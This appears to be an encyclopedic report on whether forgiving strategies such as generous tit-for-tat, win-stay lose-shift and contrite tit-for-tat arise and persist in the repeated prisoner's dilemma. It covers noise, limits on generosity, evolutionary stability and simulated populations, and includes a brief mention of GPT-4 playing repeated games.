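# Whether forgiving strategies emerge among learning agents

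## Repeated games, mistakes and what counts as a forgiving strategy

In game theory, a forgiving strategy is a rule of play that lets cooperation resume after the other side has broken it. Researchers usually study such rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, either side gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the one-round game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it after his story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to testify against the other. Researchers have since used the repeated version to model many kinds of long relationships in which each side can help or cheat the other, from animals trading favours to firms in a joint venture.

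Interest in forgiveness goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited people to submit computer programs that would play the game against one another. His first tournament drew 14 entries and his second 63. Tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both. Axelrod attributed its success to a handful of properties, including forgiveness, by which he meant the ability to return to cooperation.

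Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. TFT won about 63% of the replays. When they added a 1% chance that any move would flip to its opposite, TFT dropped out of the top ten and the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. They acknowledge that the test is a little unfair, because many entrants would probably have built in some error correction if the rules had mentioned errors. Still, TFT, the rule best known for forgiving, performs badly when players make mistakes.

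### The game and its payoffs

Axelrod's payoffs are now standard. Both players choose at the same time in each round. The table lists the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates (C) | Other defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (C)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect (D)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any payoffs with this ordering make a prisoner's dilemma. The repeated game also requires that two rounds of mutual cooperation give a player more than one round of exploiting the other and one of being exploited. The totals here are 6 and 5, so players who take turns exploiting each other average only 2.5 per round.

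If both players know which round is last, defection in that round is safe, which makes it safe in the round before, and so on back to the start. Models therefore usually use a fixed probability w that each round is followed by another, which gives an average length of 1/(1 − w) rounds.

An open-ended game allows purely selfish players to cooperate even if they never forgive. The strategy Grim, for example, cooperates until the other side defects once, then defects forever. Against Grim, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, while defecting earns 5 points once and at most 1 point a round after that. Cooperation is worth at least as much when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), that is, when w is at least one half. Without mistakes, two Grim players will then cooperate for as long as the game lasts and earn exactly what two TFT players earn.

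### Two kinds of mistake

Noise, meaning random error, comes in two forms. An implementation error occurs when a player makes a move it didn't intend, such as defecting when it meant to cooperate. In a perception error, a player misreads the other player's move, such as by recording cooperation as defection.

Boyd and Mathew (2021) point out that a player who knows it made a mistake can accept the other's retaliation without hitting back, and cooperation then recovers. But after a perception error, the two players disagree about what happened, and each may believe it was the one wronged. Nobody has measured how often perception errors occur in ordinary life, but Boyd and Mathew give reasons to think they are common. People usually have to judge whether a partner has done their share from incomplete information, and many psychological studies have found that people judge in their own favour.

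### Writing strategies down

Many strategies in this field depend only on the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected. TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0). A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last move, so it needs just two probabilities of cooperating: p if the other cooperated and q if the other defected. TFT has p = 1 and q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) keeps p = 1 but sets q above zero, so it sometimes cooperates after a defection.

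*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) sets q at one third for the payoffs above. The best value is derived from theory and depends on the payoffs. The paper also describes contrite tit-for-tat, a rule that keeps track of each player's standing. A player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round, or if it defected when it was in good standing and the other player was not. Any other defection puts it in bad standing.

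In the table below, every strategy except ALLD starts by cooperating. The third column shows what happens between two copies of a strategy after one defects by mistake. The last column gives the strategy's long-run average payoff, without noise, against an opponent that always defects.

| Strategy | Probabilities after CC, CD, DC, DD, or rule | Two copies after one mistaken defection | Average against ALLD |
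|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperate at once | 0 |
| Always defect (ALLD) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Never cooperate anyway | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Take turns defecting until the next mistake | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | Take turns defecting, with a one-in-three chance each round of stopping | 0.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Both defect once, then cooperate | 0.5 |
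| Forgiver | (1, 0, 1, 1) | Take turns defecting until the next mistake | 0.5 |
| Grim | Cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for ever | Defect for ever | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Defect only if the other defected in both of the last two rounds | Cooperate at once | 1 |
| Contrite TFT | Defect only when in good standing against a player in bad standing | One retaliation, which the other accepts, then cooperate | 1 |

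Whether a strategy restores cooperation after a mistake depends on the timing of moves as well as on its rule, so its name is a poor guide to whether it will. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied a game in which players take turns. In that game, Forgiver recovers from an accidental defection within three rounds, while TFT and WSLS do not. When two Forgiver players move simultaneously, the one that defected by accident goes back to cooperating just as its partner retaliates, then retaliates just as its partner goes back to cooperating, and the two stay out of step. WSLS repairs errors when moves are simultaneous but not when they alternate.

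### A feud between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose that two TFT players, A and B, are cooperating, and that A defects by mistake in round 2. The asterisk marks the slip.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | D* | C | D | C | D |
| B's move | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| A's points | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B's points | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. Because each player keeps copying the other's last move, they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round. Only another mistake can end this pattern. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both return to mutual cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until another mistake starts them taking turns again.

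The long-run average depends on the share of time the pair spends in mutual cooperation (x), in the feud (y) and in mutual defection (z). If each player errs with a small probability ε per round, rounds in which both err are very rare and can be ignored.

- A mistake by either player ends mutual cooperation and starts a feud, so the pair leaves that condition at rate 2ε.
- A feud turns into mutual cooperation at rate ε and into mutual defection at rate ε.
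- A mistake by either player turns mutual defection into a feud, again at rate 2ε.

Over a long game the pair must enter each condition as often as it leaves it. For mutual cooperation this means 2εx = εy, and for mutual defection 2εz = εy. The feud therefore takes up twice as much time as either of the others: x = 1/4, y = 1/2, z = 1/4. The average payoff is

1/4 × 3 + 1/2 × 2.5 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.25.

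Uninterrupted cooperation would have earned 3. Two players who tossed a coin in every round would also average 2.25, so over a long enough game TFT does no better against its copy than random play does. The error rate does not affect this result, because rarer mistakes lengthen spells of cooperation, feud and defection in the same proportion and leave their shares of the game unchanged. But if each player errs once in a hundred rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so a short match can end before either player makes one. Perception errors lead to the same figure, because TFT responds only to what it perceives as the other player's last move.

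The same calculation for two Forgivers with simultaneous moves gives 2.75. Any second mistake ends their cycle of retaliation, since even mutual defection leads both to cooperate again. For GTFT, WSLS, tit-for-two-tats and contrite TFT, the average against a copy approaches 3 as implementation errors become rare. The rules that restore cooperation also make GTFT and WSLS earn less than TFT against a constant defector (ALLD), as the last column of the table shows. Tit-for-two-tats avoids this loss against ALLD but can be exploited by a player that alternates defection and cooperation. The alternator never defects twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats never retaliates and averages 1.5 points a round, while the alternator averages 4.

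### Three behaviours under one name

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list three remedies for noise: adding generosity to a reciprocating strategy, adding contrition to it, or switching to win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which they call Pavlov. Each remedy relies on a different behaviour, but researchers have called all three forgiveness.

A player is lenient if it cooperates in the round right after the other player exploits it. In a memory-one strategy, the probability of doing so is the second of the four numbers: 1 for ALLC, 1/3 for GTFT, and 0 for TFT, WSLS and Forgiver. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber write in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that leniency requires a memory longer than one round. This is true of the kind they had in mind, which excuses a first defection and punishes a second, because a memory-one player cannot tell a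 first defection from a tenth. It can be lenient only towards all defections or towards some of them at random.

Forgiveness, in the strategic sense, is a return to cooperation after a defection, either at once or after some retaliation. Strategies differ in what must happen before they return. TFT returns after the other player cooperates, WSLS returns only after a round in which both players defected, and Forgiver returns after a single retaliation, whatever the other player did in the meantime.

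Contrition means cooperating after one's own defection and accepting the other player's retaliation without answering it. In the feud above, A plays TFT and cooperates in round 3, but it answers B's retaliation by defecting in round 4, and the feud continues. Contrite TFT in A's place would be in bad standing after its own defection, so it would cooperate despite the retaliation, and both players would be cooperating by round 4.

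A strategy can have one of these traits without the others. Fudenberg and colleagues consider a lenient version of Grim that overlooks an isolated defection but defects for ever after two consecutive rounds that each contain a defection. WSLS returns to cooperation after punishing, but it is neither lenient nor contrite. After exploiting a cooperator, it defects again because exploitation gave it a high payoff. A hypothetical version of Grim that ignored retaliation for its own mistakes would be contrite, but it would still respond to any unprovoked defection by defecting for ever.

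The three traits also divide the loss from a mistaken defection differently. Over the round of the mistake and the round after it, steady cooperation would have given each player 6 points. With two tit-for-two-tats players, the one that erred gets 8 and the other gets 3. Two contrite TFT players get 5 each. With two WSLS players, the one that erred gets 6 and the other gets 1.

Contrition works only if both players agree on who is in the wrong. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite TFT overcomes implementation errors but fails under perception errors. Suppose B wrongly records a defection by A. B retaliates, which is justified by its own records. By A's records the retaliation is unprovoked, so A retaliates in turn, and the two enter the same cycle of retaliation as a pair of TFT players. Boyd and Mathew propose a remedy in which a third party rules on what happened and both players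 accept the ruling, so that they again agree on whose turn it is to make amends. GTFT and WSLS need no such agreement, since neither keeps a record of blame.

Experiments with people show that leniency and return are separate in practice too. Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 volunteers play games with a 7/8 chance of another round, and in most sessions the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, players in games with errors cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds directly after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in games without errors. They returned to cooperation after it had broken down 18–33% of the time, compared with 6–28%. Leniency was therefore much higher in games with errors, while rates of return differed much less and their ranges overlapped. The comparison is rough because some of the error-free games came from earlier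 experiments with other designs, but a single score for forgiveness would have hidden this pattern.

Errors also help an observer distinguish strategies. Two players who cooperate in every round might be following ALLC, TFT or Grim, and their moves would be identical in each case. High cooperation among learning agents is therefore no evidence about forgiveness unless an agent defected at some point, either on its own or because the researchers made it defect.

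Moral forgiveness involves giving up resentment for reasons. None of these three behaviours is forgiveness in that sense, because a table of four probabilities represents neither resentment nor reasons.

### What it means for forgiveness to emerge

The entries in Axelrod's tournaments forgave because people had programmed them to. Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments* notes that those strategies did not evolve, and leaves open whether such traits could arise by mutation, spread through a population and persist. In this report, forgiveness is emergent when agents come to forgive although nobody programmed them to or rewarded forgiveness itself. The designer can give agents 5, 3, 1 or 0 points for the outcome of each round, but if the designer adds a bonus for making peace, the resulting forgiveness is not emergent.

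In selection, individuals don't need to learn anything. Each agent has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more leave more copies. Zagorsky and colleagues, for example, listed all 26 strategies that a simple machine with one or two internal states can carry out, and let the share of each rise or fall with its payoff. Forgiver was on the list from the start, as were Grim and ALLD, so its emergence could only mean that it became common. In models where mutation keeps producing new strategies, a forgiving rule also has to appear before it can spread.

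A single agent learns from reward by trying out moves and shifting towards those that earned more. Its opponent is often learning too, so the best reply can change while the agent is still looking for it. The designer still decides what the agent can observe, which limits the strategies it can learn. An agent that sees only the last round cannot learn tit-for-two-tats, which depends on the last two rounds, even if that strategy would earn more reward.

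The word "emerge" fits language models least well, because they learn their behaviour from human text. That text includes decades of writing about this game, with praise for tit-for-tat and advice to forgive, and everything else people have written about quarrels and making up. A model that returns to cooperation may have worked out that this will raise its score, or it may be repeating what people say one should do. The wording of the task matters too. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, OpenAI's GPT-4 began cooperating again after a defection once the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Nobody had programmed GPT-4 to forgive in this game, but the prompt gave it the usual reason to. The researchers took the idea from an experiment in which the same information made people more forgiving.

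## What theory says about how much forgiveness pays

Forgiveness benefits both players by shortening the cycles of retaliation that mistakes start. It also gives opponents more reason to defect deliberately, because some defections go unpunished. How much forgiveness helps depends on the balance between these effects, which theorists have calculated exactly for simple strategies.

### The limit on generosity

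The calculation is easiest in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c to give the other a larger benefit b. Each player gets b − c if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses c and the other gets b. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* points out that a player's total in this game depends only on how often each side cooperates, not on when.

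Suppose the opponent plays a reactive strategy, with probability p of cooperating after cooperation and q after defection. One more act of cooperation costs c now. It also raises the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round from q to p, which is worth b(p − q). The opponent remembers nothing older than the last round, so there are no further effects. Cooperation therefore pays if

b(p − q) > c, or p − q > c/b.

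This calculation is the same for every act of cooperation, so a selfish player should always cooperate if p − q is above c/b and always defect if it is below. When the two are equal, every strategy earns bq per round against this opponent, as Sigmund (2010) shows in *The Calculus of Selfishness*.

A player that always answers cooperation with cooperation has p = 1, and the condition becomes q < 1 − c/b. If the benefit is three times the cost, the player can forgive almost two thirds of defections and still make cooperation the opponent's best reply. If the benefit is one and a half times the cost, the limit falls to one third.

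Shorter games lower the limit on forgiveness. If another round follows only with probability w, the opponent may never get to reply, so p − q must exceed c/(wb). For TFT, where p − q = 1, this gives w > c/b. *Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) states the same condition for reciprocators to hold out against defectors. Noise also lowers the limit. If every move has a probability ε of flipping, the opponent's responses to cooperation and defection differ by only (1 − 2ε)(p − q). Noise therefore gives players more mistakes to forgive but slightly reduces how forgiving they can be. The reduction is small, since a 1% error rate lowers the limit only from 0.667 to 0.660 when b = 3c.

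With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the game is not a donation game. In the general formula, the payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. An opponent can try to exploit a player with p = 1 in two ways.

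- It can defect once and then cooperate again. This gains T − R at first. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − q, which costs it R − S. The detour does not pay if T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), that is, if q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).
- It can defect in every round, which earns T with probability q and P otherwise. This does not pay if qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, that is, if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

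A generous player has to deter both constant defection and alternation between defection and cooperation, so the limit on q is the smaller of the two values. In the donation game, both values equal 1 − c/b. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 2/4 = 1/2, so the limit is one third. If q were one half, a constant defector would average 3 points a round, no more than it would earn by cooperating, but an opponent that alternated would average 3.25.

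Molander (1985) introduced this kind of generosity in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* as a remedy for TFT's poor performance under noise. Nowak and Sigmund rediscovered the rule in 1992, according to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015). Their 2015 paper, *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, models a population of constant defectors, a slightly error-prone version of TFT, and a generous type with p = 1. When q is below the limit, the generous type can drive out the other two from a suitable starting mix. When q is somewhat above the limit and payoffs are like Axelrod's, defectors can still die out, but the error-prone TFT players survive alongside the generous ones because accidentally defecting against such a forgiving partner gains them more than it loses them.

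### What a mistake costs

These limits are upper bounds. Without noise, a player would have no reason to approach them, since TFT and GTFT earn the same against their own copies when nobody defects. Forgiving helps because it restores cooperation faster after an error.

After a mistake, two GTFT players with q = 1/3 have a one-in-three chance of resuming mutual cooperation in each round, so the average wait is 1/q = 3 rounds. About 13% of the time, the wait is longer than five rounds.

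WSLS and contrite TFT always need two rounds to recover from an error, but in the first round both WSLS players defect, while only one contrite TFT player does. This lowers the WSLS pair's payoff more, because with Axelrod's numbers a pair earns 1 point less than under mutual cooperation when one player defects and 4 points less when both do. The table assumes implementation errors, and its last column gives long-run averages when each player errs once in a hundred moves.

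| Two copies of | Rounds until mutual cooperation resumes | Points the pair loses per mistake | Average per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | No recovery without another mistake | 1 in every round of the feud | 2.25 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 3 on average | 3 on average | 2.97 |
| WSLS | 2 | 5 | 2.95 |
| Contrite TFT | 2 | 2 | 2.98 |

WSLS recovers sooner than GTFT on average but loses more points while doing so. All three repairs come close to the full 3 points, and even a little forgiveness gives most of the gain over TFT. A GTFT pair with q of only 0.1 takes ten rounds on average to recover but still averages about 2.91 points. An agent unsure of the exact payoffs therefore loses little by keeping q well below the limit, but exceeding it makes exploitation profitable.

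Contrite TFT loses its lead under perception errors, since only GTFT and WSLS also recover from those. GTFT ignores a third of the defections it wrongly perceives. WSLS can misread more because its next move depends on both players' last moves. Sigmund shows that the strategy's chance of going wrong is the sum of the two error rates.

Errors may also be asymmetric. A player who intends to help may not have the money, but people rarely help by accident. Sigmund analyzes the case where only intended cooperation can fail. Two TFT players then end up defecting against each other permanently, because the accidental cooperation that would end the mutual defection never happens. The payoff of a WSLS population stays the same.

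### Evolutionary stability and drift

Whether forgiveness lasts in a population is harder to answer than whether it pays against a given opponent. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can spread against it. When nearly everyone plays one strategy and a few newcomers play another, almost every game is against the common strategy. The newcomers therefore spread if they earn more against it than it earns against itself, and die out if they earn less. If the two payoffs are equal, the outcome depends on the rare games among newcomers. If those make no difference either, selection has no effect and the newcomers' share rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

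Without errors, many strategies tie. ALLC, TFT, GTFT and Grim, for example, all earn 3 points a round against one another. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1987) that no deterministic strategy can be evolutionarily stable if the game is likely enough to continue.

Whether a more forgiving strategy spreads through a TFT population depends on which other strategies are present. In a TFT population with a few tit-for-two-tats players and a few "suspicious" players, who use TFT but open with a defection, tit-for-two-tats spreads. TFT retaliates against the suspicious opening, and the two then take turns defecting, so each averages a payoff of 2.5. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate and averages close to 3, and the two strategies earn the same in all their other games. If the suspicious players were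 replaced by players that alternate between cooperation and defection, TFT would do better than tit-for-two-tats.

Mistakes break many of these ties. In *Mistakes Allow Evolutionary Stability in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1989), Boyd observed that when players make errors, every sequence of moves sometimes occurs, so any difference in how two strategies respond affects their payoffs. A strategy can then be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence. ALLD and a contrite form of TFT meet this requirement. Ordinary TFT does not, because after a partner defects by mistake, a player would earn more by ignoring the defection than by starting a cycle of retaliation.

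However, the protection can be very weak. A single ALLC player among contrite TFT players does as well as they do until one of them defects against it by mistake. A contrite TFT player would then retaliate and get 5 points while the other made amends, but the ALLC player cooperates and gets 3. It loses 2 points per mistake, or 0.02 points a round at a 1% error rate. Sigmund, who looks at the limit in which errors become vanishingly rare, treats this as no loss and concludes that ALLC can drift in. Boyd's result still holds for a very large population, where even a tiny disadvantage eventually matters, but in a small population chance can easily outweigh it.

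GTFT doesn't have even this protection. As long as p − q is above c/b, retaliating after a mistake lowers a player's payoff, so in the donation game any reactive strategy that is more cooperative can invade. This pushes generosity upwards, but only weakly when defections are rare, because in Sigmund's equations the pressure on q is proportional to 1 − p, the chance of a defection after cooperation. When p − q equals c/b, every strategy, including ALLC, earns the same against GTFT, and ALLC can become common by chance.

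Defectors can then invade. With Axelrod's payoffs, long games and very few errors, a constant defector averages 2.33 points a round against GTFT and 5 against ALLC, while cooperators earn 3 from each other. A rare defector therefore earns more than the cooperators once ALLC makes up more than a quarter of the population, if the others play GTFT. If the others play TFT, the threshold is one half, so it takes fewer unconditional cooperators for defectors to invade the more forgiving population.

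An invasion does not always succeed. Sigmund analyzes a mix of ALLC and TFT players who make no errors. With b = 3c and a 0.9 chance of another round, his formulas give two thresholds.

- If more than 37% of the players use TFT, the defectors die out immediately.
- If between about 6% and 37% do, the defectors spread at first at the expense of ALLC. Eventually they have mostly TFT players left to meet, and they vanish.
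- Below about 6%, defection takes over.

Frequent invasion attempts protect cooperation because each failed attempt removes some ALLC players. If too much time passes without an attempt, the population can drift to a share of ALLC players at which the next one succeeds.

A WSLS population resists the drift and stays cooperative because WSLS exploits ALLC. After the first mistake by either player, WSLS keeps defecting against ALLC until another mistake occurs. Over a long game, the pair spends half its time in mutual cooperation and half in exploitation, so WSLS averages 4 points and ALLC 1.5, however rare the errors are. Since WSLS players earn close to 3 from each other, ALLC cannot spread among them.

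WSLS can be vulnerable to ALLD, which earns T and P in alternate rounds against it. WSLS therefore resists invasion by ALLD only if 2R > T + P, or b > 2c in the donation game, and the condition is stricter if the game may end early. TFT needs only b > c in a long game. With Axelrod's payoffs, WSLS is exactly on the borderline, since 2 × 3 = 5 + 1.

Sigmund quantifies this contest for a population of 100 using the Moran process, a model of selection in which players copy successful types and random individuals get replaced. New strategies appear only rarely. The table shows the most common strategy over the long run and its share.

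| Strategies available | b = 2.5c | b = 4c |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD and TFT | TFT, 97% | TFT, 99% |
| ALLD, TFT and ALLC | ALLD, 64% | ALLD, 66% |
| ALLD, ALLC and WSLS | ALLD, 80% | WSLS, 90% |
| ALLD, ALLC, WSLS and TFT | WSLS, 50% | WSLS, 95% |

Adding unconditional cooperators to a population of TFT and ALLD changes it from nearly all reciprocators to mostly defectors. TFT never prevails once WSLS is available, but at the lower benefit WSLS can displace ALLD only if TFT is also present. Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, tested whether each of the 16 memory-one strategies that make no random choices apart from errors could invade every stable population they found. WSLS succeeded over a wide range of payoffs, but as the temptation to defect grew, many other strategies could too.

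### Partner strategies

Because full evolutionary stability is hard to achieve, much recent theory uses a weaker standard, the partner strategy. A partner strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more against it than that copy does. Ties are allowed, so a partner strategy may still be open to drift. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) gives the condition for reactive strategies in the donation game as p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b, which is the limit derived above with equality allowed. TFT and GTFT are partners, but ALLC is not.

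The condition sets a maximum for forgiveness but no minimum. Even Grim is a partner in a long game without errors, so agents that have learned a partner strategy have not necessarily learned to forgive. The only reason to set q above zero is noise.

A player using a partner strategy also has to accept sometimes earning less than the opponent, as GTFT does against ALLD. In *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018), Nowak accepts this as a drawback of the strategy, which is meant to make full cooperation the opponent's most profitable choice. A constant defector earns 2.33 points a round against GTFT, less than the 3 it could have earned by always cooperating. Rival strategies, by contrast, never let the opponent earn more than they do. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) notes that TFT can be both partner and rival,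 but only if players never make implementation errors.

A partner with a longer memory can spread its punishment over more rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues studied strategies that depend on the opponent's last n moves. If a partner strategy only counts defections, each defection in memory must lower its probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb). A defection stays in memory for n rounds, so at this minimum it reduces the opponent's expected payoff by n × c/(nb) × b = c, which is what the opponent saved by defecting. If b = 3c, a player with a one-round memory has to retaliate against at least a third of defections, while a player who remembers ten rounds can respond to a single defection by cooperating with a probability of about 97% in each of the next ten. The total penalty is the same in both cases.

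A player that remembers two rounds can also vary its forgiveness with the order of the opponent's moves. When b = 3c, its probabilities of cooperating after "cooperated, then defected" and after "defected, then cooperated" may add up to at most 5/3. Tit-for-two-tats sets both at 1, which exceeds this limit and explains why an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting beats it. A player could instead set the first at 1 and the second at 2/3, provided it also cooperates at most two thirds of the time after two defections in a row. This player never retaliates immediately after a first defection, but it sometimes does so a round later, even though the opponent has gone back to cooperating, and this is enough to deter exploitation. An observer who checked only the round after the defection would mistake this for unconditional forgiveness.

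### When one game spills over into another

All of these results assume that a player keeps its games separate. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*. In their model, each player plays a separate repeated game with each of several partners. In any interaction, with probability γ (the crosstalk rate), the player responds to its most recent partner's behaviour instead of the current partner's. It might do this because it confuses the two partners, or because it deliberately passes on the treatment it received.

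In the paper's example, one constant defector sat in the middle of a five-by-five grid, with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.5. When the other 24 players used TFT, defection spread from neighbour to neighbour until cooperation died out. According to the paper, this eventually happens at any positive crosstalk rate and on any network. An ordinary implementation error, by contrast, harms only the game in which it occurs. When the other 24 players used GTFT with q = 1/3 instead, only the defector's neighbours earned noticeably less, because each act of forgiveness stopped a chain of retaliation.

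Crosstalk therefore requires more forgiveness than TFT offers, but it also lowers the amount that is safe. At a crosstalk rate of γ, only a share 1 − γ of a partner's responses depend on how the player treated that partner. In a very large group where everyone plays everyone, an act of cooperation returns about b(1 − γ)(p − q), and the limit on generosity becomes roughly 1 − c/(b(1 − γ)). With b = 3c, this limit falls from 0.67 without crosstalk to 0.44 at a crosstalk rate of 0.4. By this formula, the highest tolerable crosstalk rate for q = 1/3 is 0.5. Reiter and colleagues calculated 0.41 for a group of 16, in which a single defector also lowers the others' earnings. When the 16 stood in a circle and played only their two neighbours, GTFT withstood rates of up to 0.85. With only two partners, a player's most recent partner is often the current one, and crosstalk then does no harm.

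They also calculated which q gives the conditional cooperators the greatest relative advantage over the lone defector. Without crosstalk, the best q is zero, which is plain TFT. As crosstalk increases, the best q first rises, because a little forgiveness keeps defection from spreading. It then falls, because defection spreads anyway and extra forgiveness mainly benefits the defector.

*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) describes a similar upper limit on generosity for players who base some of their decisions on how third parties treated them. When its model has exactly one cooperative equilibrium in which every newcomer gets the same payoff, and generosity in that equilibrium is q*, every lower level of generosity also supports full cooperation if there are no errors.

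Crosstalk is less damaging when no player always defects. If everyone plays GTFT and one player defects once, the group returns to full cooperation faster with crosstalk than without it. This is because crosstalk makes players update their behaviour towards each partner more often, and every update under GTFT favours cooperation. Players always cooperate after receiving cooperation, and still cooperate with probability q after receiving a defection.

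## Strategies evolved in simulated populations and tournaments

A strategy that could persist once it was common may never become common. To test whether forgiving strategies become common, researchers start a simulated population with a mixture of strategies, or with only defectors, and let selection run. In the simplest simulations, only the shares of the original strategies can change. Others let new strategies appear, or give players new ways to settle a dispute.

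### From defection to generosity

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund started a simulated population with 99 reactive strategies, which had random values of p and q, and one strategy very close to TFT. Each strategy's share then grew or shrank according to its average payoff. No new strategies could appear.

Strategies close to always defect (ALLD) spread first, since a random collection contains many players that keep cooperating with a defector. Once those players had nearly died out, the defectors had almost nobody left to exploit and earned little from each other. The strategy close to tit-for-tat (TFT), by then very rare, recovered and displaced them. It later lost ground to generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which forgives about a third of defections, and the population stayed with GTFT. Discover magazine wrote that the nice strategies needed help from less nice ones, which then disappeared.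 Sigmund told the magazine that generous cooperation was by no means the usual outcome.

GTFT needs TFT to reduce the number of defectors first because it loses too much to them. With Axelrod's payoffs, long games and a 1% error rate, GTFT players in a population of constant defectors earn more than the defectors only once they make up a little over a third of the population. For TFT the threshold is just under 1%. TFT loses so little to a defector that even rare meetings with other TFT players make up for the loss. Repeated retaliation between TFT players seriously lowers their payoffs only when TFT is common, and by then few defectors are left to exploit GTFT.

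Selection could favor generosity only if the random sample included a strategy near GTFT. The limit on generosity for these payoffs is one third, which explains the final value of q.

### Mutation and population size

Once mutation can introduce new strategies, evolution no longer ends at GTFT. Lorens Imhof and Nowak devised a method for tracking what happens next, which Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) describe and use in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. Everyone starts with the same strategy. A single mutant appears with a strategy picked at random from the whole range, and it either takes over the population or dies out before the next mutant appears. The payoffs of the two strategies determine its chance of taking over in a Moran process. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* explains that in the older method, adaptive dynamics, each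 mutant differs only very slightly from the rest of the population, so defectors would have to become reciprocators in small steps.

Baek and colleagues illustrate the resulting cycle with the four reactive strategies that make no random choices: ALLD, ALLC, TFT and the reverse of TFT. Their population has 100 players, the error rate is 1%, and a cooperator gives up 60% of what the other player gains. A single TFT player has a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of defectors, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage. ALLC then easily invades TFT because it avoids feuds, and ALLD invades ALLC. Over the long run, the population plays ALLD 62% of the time, TFT 27% and ALLC 4%. If players can also use probabilities between 0 and 1, GTFT becomes available, which raises cooperation when cooperators give up little.

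GTFT gives way to defectors in a similar way, since a GTFT population can drift to ALLC. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) report in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that how long GTFT lasts depends on how often mutants arrive. In a simplified version of their model, 100 players could use only ALLD, ALLC or a GTFT with q = 0.1, and a player who cooperated gave up 70% of what the other player gained. When players revising their strategy picked a new one at random less than about 0.4% of the time, almost everyone played ALLD almost all the time. At rates between about 2.5% and 6%, most players used GTFT and the cooperation rate was around 90%.

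Tkadlec and colleagues give two reasons. Frequent mutation keeps adding GTFT players to a population of defectors, which makes it more likely that enough are present at once to do well. It also keeps a few defectors in a population of GTFT players. These defectors exploit ALLC more than GTFT, so ALLC earns less than GTFT and can no longer spread by drift. Failed invasions give the same protection in Sigmund's analysis, but here mutation constantly supplies the invaders.

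When the players could use any reactive strategy, the successful forgivers spread over the whole range of generosity, from q = 0 up to the theoretical limit of 1 − c/b. A population could therefore be fully cooperative while forgiving a great deal or almost nothing. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010), an earlier study of evolving probabilities, also found that the mutation rate, along with how quickly players are replaced and how much they remember, helps determine whether a population ends in cooperation or defection.

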